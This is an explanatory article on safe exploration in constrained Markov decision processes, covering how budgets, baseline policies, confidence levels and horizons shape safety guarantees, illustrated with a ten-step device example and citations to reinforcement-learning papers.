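# Parameter choice and guarantees in safe exploration algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes

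## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and which numbers must be chosen?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of decisions to collect reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost within a budget. The cost represents whatever the designer wants to limit, such as the radiated power of a wireless transmitter or how often a self-driving car brakes or accelerates (*DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021). *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of bidding agents in advertising auctions that must not run out of money. Operations researchers had worked on such problems for decades before Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, but most work on safe reinforcement learning now starts from Altman's formulation, according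 to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026).

If the agent knows how its environment behaves, finding the best policy is a routine computation, at least for small problems. An agent without that knowledge has to learn by trying actions, which can exceed the budget. Safe exploration is the problem of staying within the budget while learning a good policy. How well an algorithm does this depends on a few numbers. Some come with the problem, the user picks others, and the algorithm computes the rest.

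### The model and a small example

The version that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use has these parts. The agent acts in episodes of H steps, where H is the horizon. At each step it finds itself in a state s and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r(s,a) and incurs a cost c(s,a), both between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′|s,a). A policy π fixes, for every step and every state, the probability of each action. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of an episode under π, and C(π) for the expected total cost. The safety budget τ is a number between 0 and H, and the CMDP problem is:

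maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ τ.

A policy is safe if it meets the constraint. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own budget, and a safe policy stays within all of them. Other formulations let the agent run forever and use a discount factor to give later steps less weight. Notation also varies between papers. For example, Kushwaha and colleagues write d for the budget, whereas d below is a margin.

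The constraint limits an average over episodes, so a safe policy can still produce single episodes that cost more than τ. It also applies to the policy as a whole and not to particular states or actions. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) shows why with a small counterexample in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state but differ in how often they take it.

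For example, a device might run for 10 steps with a total cost budget of 5. In each step it runs either in fast mode, with reward 1 and cost 1, or in slow mode, with reward 0 and cost 0. There is only one state, so only the share of steps in fast mode matters. A policy with share p has a total reward of 10p and a total cost of 10p. Without a budget, the best policy would always use fast mode and earn 10. With the budget, the best policy uses fast mode half the time and earns 5. No learning algorithm can earn the other 5 within the budget. Researchers therefore measure regret, the reward a learner loses over all its episodes, against the best safe policy rather than the best policy overall.

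The device resembles a published test problem. Bura and colleagues simulate media streaming from a wireless base station, with episodes of 10 steps, a fast service that costs 1 per use and a budget of 5. Their problem has more structure, because the state is the number of packets in the receiver's buffer (0 to 20) and the aim is to keep the buffer from running empty. It therefore matters when the agent uses the fast service as well as how often, so a share p no longer describes the policy.

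### Occupancy measures and the linear program

For such problems, a useful description of a policy is its occupancy measure, the list of probabilities qₕ(s,a) that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. These probabilities add up to 1 at each step, and so to H over an episode of H steps. Summing qₕ(s,a) over the steps gives the expected number of visits to each state-action pair in an episode.

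The point of the change of description is that it makes everything linear. As a function of the action probabilities, the expected cost is awkward: the chance of being in a given state at step 7 is a sum of products of action probabilities from the six steps before. As a function of the occupancy measure it is only a weighted sum, with c(s,a) as the weights, and the same goes for the reward. The conditions that make a list of numbers a genuine occupancy measure are linear too. So the CMDP problem becomes:

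- maximise the sum of qₕ(s,a)·r(s,a) over all steps, states and actions;
- keep the sum of qₕ(s,a)·c(s,a) at or below τ;
- for every state s′ and every step after the first, make the total probability of being in s′ equal to the probability flowing into it, which is the sum of qₕ₋₁(s,a)·P(s′|s,a);
- at the first step, match the given starting distribution, and let no qₕ(s,a) be negative.

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The streaming problem has 21 buffer levels, 2 services and 10 steps, so its linear program has 420 variables. In the resulting policy, the probability of action a in state s at step h is qₕ(s,a) divided by the sum of qₕ(s,b) over all actions b.

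An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses actions at random, but a CMDP may not. Suppose the device's budget were 4.5. A deterministic policy can use fast mode in four steps and earn 4, but a fifth fast step would exceed the budget. A policy that uses fast mode in four steps and flips a fair coin to decide on a fifth uses 4.5 of the budget and earns 4.5, on average. This example shows that a single constraint can make randomising necessary, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect that need with multiple constraints.

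The linear program shows how much randomising a budget can require. Without the budget, the feasible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces whose corners are deterministic policies, and a linear objective always has a maximum at some corner. The budget cuts through this solid, and any new corner lies on an edge between two old ones, so the best safe policy is a mixture of at most two deterministic policies. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove more generally that for problems with nonnegative total costs and J constraints, a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies suffices. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that discounted problems with M constraints require at most M actions beyond those of a deterministic policy.

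Sometimes the device can vary its speed over time instead of flipping a coin. With a budget of 5, it can run fast in five fixed steps and slow in the other five. For long-run averages with a single constraint, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that a round-robin policy like this is optimal. A ten-step episode is too short for this to work in general, because a fixed schedule can only use whole units of the budget.

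Bellman's principle of optimality, which makes ordinary Markov decision processes easier to solve, can also fail in CMDPs. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. But a CMDP's budget limits the expected cost computed from the start, so the cost the agent may incur in one branch of events depends on what the policy would have incurred in branches that did not occur. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports cases in which the only optimal policy violates the principle.

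The main alternative to the linear program is the Lagrangian method, which charges a penalty λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost and solves an ordinary problem with reward r − λc. For the device, the best policy is always fast when λ is below 1 and always slow when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, every policy is optimal for the penalised problem, including ones that cost 10. The correct multiplier is therefore 1, but setting λ to 1 is not enough to select the policy that uses fast mode half the time.

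### Why a learner needs to know something safe at the start

Work on safe exploration grew out of an objection to the guarantees of ordinary exploration algorithms, which assume that the agent can get from any state back to any other and so recover from every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel pointed out that most physical systems break before any reasonable exploration has taken place. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own after a crash. They defined a policy as safe if the agent could return to its home state with at least a chosen probability whenever someone recalled it. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they imposed a stricter condition that takes the form of a CMDP and solved it by a linear program over occupancy measures. For algorithms that work directly with a cost budget, safety instead means that every policy the learner plays, from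 the first episode on, satisfies C(π) ≤ τ.

No learner can guarantee safety in every episode without prior knowledge. Suppose the device has two unlabelled switches, one for each mode, and the budget is 4. A learner that presses the first switch in a share p of the steps incurs a cost of either 10p or 10(1 − p), depending on which switch is the fast one. One of these numbers is at least 5, so every first episode is unsafe in one of the two cases. Always using the slow switch would be safe, but the learner can't tell which switch that is. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can combine safety in every episode with regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, even in problems with no states.

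The usual remedy is a baseline policy π⁰ that the user knows is safe, though it normally earns little reward. Stradi and colleagues argue that assuming such a policy is realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. In the device example, the baseline uses fast mode a tenth of the time and has an expected cost of 1 and an expected reward of 1. The baseline margin d is the budget minus the baseline's expected cost, so here d = 4.

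The baseline has to be strictly safe, with d above zero, because the learner uses that margin to explore. Even before it has any data, the learner knows that no policy can have an expected cost above 10. If it plays the baseline with probability 5/9 and an untested policy with probability 4/9, the expected cost is at most 5/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 10 = 5. A baseline with an expected cost of 5 would leave no room for this. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) requires only an upper bound on the baseline's cost and computes d from that. A user who knew only that the device's baseline had a cost of at most 2 would have to use d = 3.

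The Slater margin ρ is the largest slack below the budget that any policy achieves. With several budgets, it is the largest slack that a single policy can keep in all of them at once. It is named after Slater's condition in optimisation theory, which requires that some point satisfy the constraints with slack. The baseline is itself a policy, so d is never larger than ρ. For the device, ρ = 5, because always running slow incurs no cost. The learner is told d but has to discover ρ, and Zuo and Stradi stress that ρ can be much larger than d.

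### Who supplies which number

| Number | Meaning | Who supplies it | In the device example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon H | steps in an episode | the problem | 10 |
| Safety budget τ | largest expected total cost a policy may have | the problem | 5 |
| Slater margin ρ | largest slack that any policy achieves | the problem, but the learner does not know it | 5 |
| Baseline policy π⁰ and margin d | a policy known to be safe, and its slack | the user, from prior knowledge | fast a tenth of the time, d = 4 |
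| Confidence level δ | probability with which the guarantee may fail | the user | for instance 0.01 |
| Tolerance ε | how far the final policy may fall short | the user | for instance 0.5 |
| Tightening x | how much the algorithm cuts the budget to allow for estimation errors | the algorithm | for instance 0.5 |

The confidence level δ is needed because the learner estimates costs and transitions from random samples, which can be misleading. Liu and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy used in every episode is safe. Other papers use δ differently. Bura and colleagues prove safety with probability 1 − 5δ, so a user who wants a failure probability of 0.05 has to set δ to 0.01. In Moldovan and Abbeel's paper, δ is the probability of being able to return home, so a larger δ is safer.

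Lowering δ, the permitted failure probability, requires fairly little extra data. After N visits to a state-action pair at a given step, Liu and colleagues use a confidence interval of half-width √(Z/N), where Z is the logarithm of 16|S|²|A|HK/δ. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and K is the number of episodes. For the device over 1,000 episodes, lowering δ a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001, raises Z from about 15.0 to 19.6. This makes every interval about 14 per cent wider, and the learner needs about 31 per cent more data to restore the original width.

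The tolerance ε applies to algorithms that explore for a while and then return one final policy. With ε = 0.5, a final policy for the device may earn 4.5 instead of 5. In some settings the same tolerance applies to the budget, so a policy that has a cost of 5.5 is also acceptable. Algorithms judged by regret, such as those of Liu and colleagues and of Bura and colleagues, have no ε to set.

### The price of tightening

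A learner that only has estimates of the costs cannot aim exactly at the budget τ, because any underestimate would make it exceed the budget. The standard precaution, called tightening, is to replace τ with a smaller budget τ − x, where x is large enough to cover the estimation error. This lowers the reward, and a short argument bounds the loss.

Let π⋆ be the best safe policy. At the start of each episode, flip a biased coin and play the baseline π⁰ for the whole episode with probability x/d, and π⋆ otherwise. This requires x to be no larger than d. Since π⋆ costs at most τ and the baseline costs τ − d, the expected cost of the mixture is at most

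(1 − x/d)·τ + (x/d)·(τ − d) = τ − x.

The mixture therefore fits the tightened budget. Its expected reward falls short of the reward of π⋆ by

(x/d)·(R(π⋆) − R(π⁰)).

The best policy under the tightened budget earns at least as much reward as the mixture, so tightening by x loses at most x/d times the reward gap between the best policy under the original budget and the baseline. Liu and colleagues use this argument in their regret analysis. Following the mixture requires remembering the result of the coin flip, which an ordinary policy cannot do, so they cite a theorem from Altman's book, which shows that for every such mixture there is an ordinary policy with the same expected totals.

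In the device example, tightening the budget by 0.5 requires a weight of 0.5/4 = 0.125 on the baseline. The reward gap is 5 − 1 = 4, so the loss is at most 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. The mixture runs fast in 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.45 of the steps, so its cost and reward are both 4.5. The bound is exact here because no policy can earn more than 4.5 on a budget of 4.5.

The bound is often looser. A learner that does not know the rewards cannot compute the gap, so Liu and colleagues replace it with its largest possible value, H. The bound then becomes xH/d, which is 1.25 for the device, where the true loss is 0.5. A bad baseline also inflates the bound. Suppose the baseline runs the device fast in four steps out of ten and throws the output away, so that it costs 4 and earns nothing. Then d = 1, the weight for x = 0.5 is one half, and the bound is 2.5. The true loss is still 0.5, because the best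 policy on a budget of 4.5 still earns 4.5. The bound is larger only because it relies on mixing with a poor policy. The same argument works with any strictly safe policy. With the always-slow policy, the weight is 0.1 and the gap is 5, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the true loss. In this sense ρ is a property of the problem itself, whereas d depends on the baseline the learner starts with.

The mixing bound can also be shown on a plot of the best achievable reward against the budget. Mixing two policies mixes their costs and rewards in the same proportion, so the curve never falls below a straight line between two of its points. The mixing bound is the line from the baseline's cost and reward to the best safe policy's, and the curve lies on or above it. The slope of the curve at τ is the Lagrange multiplier λ, the reward lost per unit of budget for a very small cut. For the device, the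 slope is 1 everywhere up to a budget of 10.

By the same argument, the tolerance ε limits the tightening x. If tightening is the only source of shortfall, a user who accepts a shortfall of ε allows x to be as large as εd divided by the reward gap, which is 0.5 for the device with ε = 0.5. If the gap is known only to be at most H, x can be no larger than εd/H = 0.2. The algorithm must then estimate the expected cost of its policies to within 0.2 before it can rely on that margin.

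## What can a safety guarantee promise during learning?

Researchers use the phrase "safe exploration" for several different guarantees. One is that every episode's policy stays within the budget. Some algorithms have only a weaker guarantee, such as a proof that the cost is close to the budget on average. A stronger one, such as a limit on the actual cost of each episode, is needed in some applications. The table lists seven guarantees, roughly from weakest to strongest. In it, πₖ is the policy of episode k, K is the number of episodes, Σₖ is a sum over all episodes, and Σₕ is a sum over the steps of one episode. (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

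| Guarantee | Formula | What it still allows on the device with budget 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe final policy | C(π_final) ≤ τ | a cost of 10 in every training episode |
| Average violation at most ε | (1/K)·Σₖ(C(πₖ) − τ) ≤ ε | for ε = 0.5, costs that alternate between 2 and 9 |
| Signed cumulative violation at most B | Σₖ(C(πₖ) − τ) ≤ B | costs that alternate between 2 and 8 |
| Positive violation at most B | Σₖ(C(πₖ) − τ)₊ ≤ B | up to B/5 episodes with a cost of 10 |
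| Every episode's policy within budget | P(C(πₖ) ≤ τ for all k) ≥ 1 − δ | single episodes that happen to cost more than 5 |
| Every step's mean cost below a threshold | E[c(sₕ,aₕ)] ≤ ξₕ for all h | the same, if each threshold is 0.5 |
| Realised cost within budget | P(Σₕ c(sₕ,aₕ) ≤ τ) = 1 | five fast steps in a row |

The last two rows describe a single policy. For safety during training, they have to hold for every πₖ.

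### The final policy and the average

A guarantee for the final policy is enough if the learner trains in a simulator, where violations do no harm. It is not enough on a real device, because it does not limit violations during training. The learner could use fast mode throughout each of 1,000 episodes and then return a policy with a cost of 5.

A bound on the average violation covers the training run. It also gives the user a policy to deploy. If the user picks one of the K policies at random, its expected cost is the average over training, which is at most τ + ε. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, compare seven policy-gradient algorithms, which improve a policy by small changes to its parameters. Four of them bound the average violation by ε, a fifth reduces that bound to zero, and a sixth guarantees safety only for the last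 policy. Only the seventh, the log-barrier algorithm that they analyse, keeps all successive policies safe with high probability. They object to average guarantees because the cost can exceed the budget in any single iteration.

The signed cumulative violation is the same sum without the division by K, so an average violation of at most ε means a signed cumulative violation of at most εK. Many papers prove a bound on the cumulative violation that grows like √K, so the bound on the average shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

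### How violations cancel

Suppose a learner alternates between two policies for the device, one with an expected cost of 2 and one with an expected cost of 8. The first is 3 below the budget and the second is 3 above it, so the signed violation over each pair of episodes is zero. The rewards are also 2 and 8, which average 5, the reward of the best safe policy, so the regret is zero too. The learner has zero signed violation and zero regret even though it exceeds the budget by 3 in every other episode, which adds up to a positive violation of 1,500 over 1,000 episodes.

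Even a constant bound on the total signed violation does not rule out this behaviour. Liu and colleagues call this goal bounded violation and define it for learners that know no safe policy. If the alternating learner starts with the policy that violates the constraint, its running total alternates between 3 and 0, so it satisfies a bound of 3 throughout.

Lagrangian methods can produce this pattern by themselves, because the device's best policy switches from always fast to always slow as the penalty λ passes 1. If an algorithm always plays the best policy for the current λ, then adjusts λ by 0.01 for each unit of cost above or below the budget, raising it when the cost is above and lowering it when the cost is below, λ can move back and forth across 1. Starting from λ = 0.98, the device runs fast throughout and incurs a cost of 10, which raises λ to 1.03. The device then runs slow throughout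 and incurs no cost, which returns λ to 0.98. Smaller adjustments do not help. With adjustments of 0.001 and a start at 0.998, λ alternates between 0.998 and 1.003, and the costs still alternate between 10 and 0.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, attribute the cancellation to such oscillations in the optimisation method and not to loose proofs. They simulated a standard primal-dual algorithm, which updates the policy and λ together, on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps. The algorithm kept exceeding the constraint for as long as they ran it, although its average error shrank. Changing the learning rate affected the speed of the oscillations but not their size. They also ran a version with extra terms that damp the oscillations. Which algorithm looked safer depended on the measure, since the standard one did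 better on the signed measures and the damped one on the positive measures.

In a more recent experiment, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a primal-dual method that has only an average guarantee. On a problem with six states and three constraints, 66.6 per cent of its successive policies violated at least one constraint when the feedback had little noise, and 68.9 per cent did when it had more. When they used the method to tune a small language model under a harmlessness constraint, 43.5 per cent of the policies violated the constraint.

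### What a bound on the positive violation adds

The positive violation counts only the excesses, which rules out cancellation. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) used both sums and noted that a bound on the positive violation implies the same bound on the signed one, but not the reverse. They bounded the positive violation for their algorithms based on linear programs, but could bound only the signed violation for their Lagrangian algorithms. They left open whether the positive violation could be bounded for Lagrangian methods too, and Müller and colleagues later proved such a bound for a primal-dual algorithm with damping.

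A bound on the positive violation also limits the number of bad episodes, as Müller and colleagues show. Suppose the positive violation over K = 10,000 episodes is at most √K = 100. Every episode that exceeds the budget by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.5 to that total, so there are at most 200 such episodes, or 2 per cent. The bound does not limit how many episodes exceed the budget by a tiny amount, but tightening the budget can. If the learner aims for a budget of 4.9 and the same bound holds for the tightened problem, at most 100/0.1 = 1,000 episodes can exceed the true budget of 5 at all.

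This guarantee does not limit how bad a single episode can be. A total violation of 100 could come from 20 episodes at the maximum cost of 10. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, an algorithm that keeps the positive violation nearly constant as training goes on, and gives two examples of harm that does not average out. In a power grid, violations add up as mechanical or thermal stress, which a sum of excesses describes well. In automated anaesthesia, a few severe breaches can cause irreversible harm. The sum describes anaesthesia less well, because it counts one breach of 5 the same as fifty of 0.1.

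The names for these guarantees are easy to confuse. Müller and colleagues call the positive violation "strong" and the signed one "weak". *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) calls the positive violation "hard constraint violation" and proves a bound on it that grows like √K. Zuo and Stradi use "hard constraints" for the much stronger requirement that no episode's policy violates any constraint. A learner can therefore have a √K bound on its hard constraint violation and still violate constraints in some episodes.

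### Which policies have to be safe

Liu and colleagues prove the guarantee for every episode for their algorithm OptPess-LP, and Bura and colleagues prove it for DOPE. This guarantee is rare among algorithms for expected budgets. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists 17 works on that problem in which the agent learns by interacting with its environment, and only DOPE has a safety guarantee during training.

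The guarantee has to specify which policies it covers. Ni and Kamgarpour define safe exploration for the sequence of policies that an algorithm produces, one per update. Some algorithms also run other policies between updates. Zeroth-order methods, for example, shift a policy's parameters slightly in random directions and run the shifted versions to estimate which change would improve the policy. Suppose the current device policy uses fast mode 49 per cent of the time, at an expected cost of 4.9. Raising that share by two percentage points gives an unsafe policy, with an expected cost of 5.1. Every policy in the sequence could therefore be safe while the learner collects some of its data with unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues instead require every policy executed to collect data to be safe, and their algorithm ZO-LBPG leaves enough margin for the shifts.

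A similar question comes up when a learner chooses between whole policies at random. S-OPS, the algorithm Zuo and Stradi analyse, tosses a biased coin at the start of each episode to choose the baseline or a new candidate, then follows that policy for all steps. The device's mixture of the baseline and an untested policy works this way. It is within the budget on average, but after the toss the expected cost is 1 if the baseline was chosen and may be as high as 10 if the untested policy was. Zuo and Stradi count the mixture as the episode's policy, so their guarantee holds even if the candidate violates the budget whenever it runs. That may be fine for an operator who pays for total energy use over many episodes, but not for one whose battery has to last through each episode.

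### What the confidence level covers

The probability 1 − δ is taken over the data the learner uses to build its estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of its confidence intervals contain the true values throughout training. When they do, the algorithm ensures that every policy it runs has an expected cost within the budget. If any interval is wrong, the guarantee does not limit how many episodes use a policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget.

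δ bounds the probability that a training run has any unsafe policy, not the share of episodes that may exceed the budget. With δ = 0.01, a run will most likely have no unsafe policy, but the remaining 1 per cent of runs might have many, because later episodes reuse the same misleading data. An episode on the device can exceed the budget by at most 5 in expectation, so over 1,000 episodes the failure event can add up to 0.01 × 1,000 × 5 = 50 to the expected positive violation. To keep this number constant in longer runs, a user has to lower δ in proportion to 1/K.

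A guarantee that limits the failure probability of each episode separately would be much weaker than one that covers all episodes together. If each of 1,000 episodes had a 1 per cent chance of an unsafe policy, we would expect about ten unsafe policies. If the failures were independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. Episodes share data, so their failures are not independent in practice. Proofs therefore use the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. To keep the total failure probability over K episodes at or below δ, the learner can allow each episode a failure probability of δ/K.

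Chen and colleagues explicitly divide the total allowed failure probability, δ₀, across T iterations. Their analysis gives a failure probability of δ per iteration, which adds up to Tδ, so they set δ = δ₀/T. Each iteration needs 2m + 1 estimates for m constraints, so δ must be divided among those estimates. With 2,000 iterations, three constraints and a total failure probability of 1 per cent, each estimate may fail with a probability of about 0.00007 per cent.

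Covering many episodes is less demanding than it sounds, because the number of episodes, K, like δ, appears only inside the logarithm in Liu and colleagues' formula for the interval width. For the device with δ = 0.01, covering 1,000 episodes instead of one makes the intervals about 29 per cent wider. Going from 1,000 to a million episodes adds another 18 per cent. The user must fix K in advance to use the formula. If training has no fixed end, the user could instead allow episode k a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), since these probabilities add up to at most δ however long training lasts.

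### Expected cost and realised cost

Even with exact estimates, individual episodes can have a high cost, because the budget limits only the average. One version of the device's best safe policy flips a fair coin at every step to choose between fast and slow mode. Ten flips have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 386 include six or more fast steps, so 37.7 per cent of episodes cost more than 5. A learner could follow this policy in every episode and still satisfy Liu and colleagues' condition for any δ.

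One remedy is to lower the expected-cost budget. If the policy uses fast mode with probability 0.30 at each step, the chance that an episode's total cost exceeds 5 is 4.7 per cent, and with probability 0.31 it is 5.5 per cent. To keep the chance below 5 per cent, the user has to set the budget near 3, which reduces the expected reward from 5 to about 3.

Much of that loss is avoidable. The policy that runs fast in five fixed steps also earns 5, and none of its episodes costs more than 5, but an expected-cost budget does not distinguish it from the coin-flipping policy. A budget of 3 is also not always low enough. A policy that runs fast throughout in 30 per cent of episodes and slow throughout in the rest has an expected cost of 3, and exceeds 5 in 30 per cent of episodes. If the user knows only the policy's expected cost, the budget has to be 0.3. An episode that exceeds the limit costs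 at least 6, so the chance of one is at most the expected cost divided by 6, which is 5 per cent for a budget of 0.3.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cost function can make an expected-cost constraint imply a probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent. A common probabilistic constraint limits the chance of ever entering an unsafe state. That chance is at most the expected number of steps in unsafe states, so limiting the expected number to 0.05 keeps the chance to at most 5 per cent. But this can be too strict. An agent that enters an unsafe region in 2 per cent of episodes and stays there for ten steps each time has an expected number of 0.2, which exceeds the limit even though its chance of entering is below 5 per cent.

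Averaging over steps has the opposite problem. If a ten-step policy is in a safe state 95 per cent of the time on average, the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.5, and up to half of all episodes may contain an unsafe step. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that such an average is necessary but not sufficient for safety throughout an episode, and adds a slack term that raises the required average. In the ten-step example, an average of 99.5 per cent would ensure that at least 95 per cent of episodes have no unsafe steps.

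The strictest version limits the realised cost of every episode rather than the expected cost. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires this even during training. The agent can meet such a limit by tracking its remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues show that the limit holds if and only if no step costs more than the budget remaining at that point. On the device, the agent may use fast mode up to five times, and it loses no reward. But a limit that must hold with probability 1 can be impossible to meet. If slow mode had a 1 per cent chance of costing 1 at each step, even a policy that always ran slow would have a tiny chance of exceeding 5.

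### Limits per episode and limits per step

A limit on each step's mean cost instead restricts how the expected cost is spread across steps. If the threshold is 0.5 at every step, the thresholds add up to 5, so any policy that meets them also meets the expected budget. The coin-flipping policy meets them, but the policy with five fixed fast steps doesn't, because its mean cost in those steps is 1. Under a limit of 5 on the realised cost, the fixed policy passes and the coin-flipping policy fails. Neither guarantee is stronger than the other, which is one reason the order in the table is only rough. Wachi and colleagues also rewrite an expected budget as a set of per-step limits. Each limit is then the expected remaining budget, which depends on the cost the policy has already incurred, so the rewriting gives no extra protection to any single step.

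Per-step limits can also apply to the actual cost in every episode. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that this can be too conservative. A drone's energy use can peak briefly without harm, as long as it does not drain the battery. The device is an extreme case, since any limit below 1 on the actual cost of a step rules out fast mode and reduces the reward from 5 to 0.

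The argument for per-step limits is that a single action can cause damage that later caution cannot repair. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the examples of fatal car crashes and surgical mistakes. They point out that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes errors are recoverable, often by bounding how bad one step can be. Work on CMDPs with a baseline policy, including that of Liu and colleagues, depends on such a bound.

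How often the learner can try an untested policy depends on the most an episode can cost. In this example the probability is 4/9 because no episode costs more than 10. If an episode could cost 1,000, the same calculation would allow a probability of only 4/999, or 0.4 per cent, and with no upper limit on the cost the probability would be zero. Even 0.4 per cent would be hard to call safe if a cost of 1,000 stood for a death, since the expected budget would permit about one death in every 250 episodes. For such cases, Liaw and Plaut drop the upper limit and assume instead that the agent can always decline to act, and that the consequences of acting change only gradually as situations become less familiar. Other methods confine the agent to states and actions that they have already certified as safe.

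## How long should the horizon be, and how does the budget scale with it?

In the examples so far, each episode has a fixed number of steps and one budget covers them all. Many systems have no natural last step, and many algorithms count cost differently from the user who set the budget. A user might allow a robot 25 collisions in 1,000 steps, while the algorithm uses a discounted sum, in which later collisions count less. The user then has to convert the budget and decide how much of a run the algorithm should record or simulate. Below, T is the length of the task for which the user set the budget, and H is the step at which the algorithm stops counting.

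### Three ways to count cost

The simplest method is to add up the cost over T steps with equal weights. This suits tasks with a natural end, such as a delivery or a working day.

The second method multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1 and the steps are numbered from 0. The expected sum of these discounted costs equals the expected total cost of a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. Such a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so this number is called the effective horizon, and it is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If nothing in the real system ends runs early, discounting is mostly a mathematical convenience that keeps the sum over an endless run finite. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a fixed-horizon problem is not simply a special case of a discounted one, because its rewards and costs can change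 from step to step.

The third method is the long-run average, the limit of the cost per step as the run gets longer. It suits systems that run indefinitely, such as a sensor network with a limit on average power. But no finite amount of harm affects it, so a machine that causes damage for its first million steps and none afterwards has an average cost of zero.

The table applies these methods to two policies, with a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps. One policy has a cost of 1 at each of the first 25 steps, and the other has a cost of 1 at each of steps 500 to 699. Neither has any other cost, however long the run lasts.

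| Method | Budget | 25 early costs | 200 late costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over 1,000 steps | 25 | 25 (allowed) | 200 (violation) |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 2.5 | 22.2 (violation) | 0.57 (allowed) |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 15.8 | 24.7 (violation) | 110 (violation) |
| Long-run average | 0.025 per step | 0 (allowed) | 0 (allowed) |

### Converting the budget

The discounted budgets in the table come from a standard formula. A budget b over T steps allows an average cost of b/T per step. If the agent incurs exactly that cost at every step, its discounted total is

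(b/T) · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = (b/T) · (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

With b = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the discounted budget is 0.025 × 100 = 2.5, since γᵀ is almost zero. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) explicitly assumes that costs occur uniformly over the episode to derive the formula. For long episodes, the formula simplifies to the allowed cost per step divided by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99, an allowance of one dangerous action in ten steps becomes a discounted budget of 10.

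The conversion is unreliable when costs are not uniform. The 200 late costs are eight times the original budget, but their discounted sum is only 0.57, less than a quarter of the discounted budget of 2.5. In the worst case, an agent could incur no cost for 367 steps and then a cost of 1 at each of the remaining 633, and its discounted total would still be just under 2.5. The discounted constraint can also be too strict. A cost of 1 at each of the first three steps adds up to 2.97, which violates the constraint even if the agent incurs no further cost. With these numbers, a cost counts for more than its proportional share up to step 229 and for less afterwards.

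A larger γ makes the weights more even. At γ = 0.999 the last step still has a weight of 0.37, and the late costs come to about seven times the converted budget. Costs and rewards can have different discounts, so a user can keep γ = 0.99 for the reward and choose a value closer to 1 for the cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, defines a separate cost discount factor. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that the gap between the discounted and undiscounted state distributions disappears as γ approaches 1, and that the resulting error in the policy gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ.

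Another option is to use the discounted budget only where an approximation does little harm. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, use the conversion to compare individual actions, and call it "a scale calibration rather than an unbiased estimate". Their penalty for cost, the Lagrange multiplier, instead responds to the undiscounted cost of up to ten recently completed episodes, so it still rises if a policy's costs come late. The mean final cost was within budget on all seven simulated robot tasks, although one of the five training runs on one task ended at 10.9 against a budget of 10. These results cover only final policies, and Li and colleagues state that they do not imply safe exploration.

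Comparing real episode costs with the budget requires complete episodes, which fast simulators often do not provide. A graphics processor can run thousands of copies of an environment at once, and the learner may update its policy after only ten steps in each. Ten steps can't cost more than 10, so comparing their cost with a budget of 25 would make the constraint meaningless. Scaling the budget down to 0.25, the share for ten steps of a 1,000-step episode, would again assume uniform costs. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, instead start groups of environments at different points of the episode. With ten steps per group, 100 groups cover the whole episode, and the sum of their average costs estimates its total cost.

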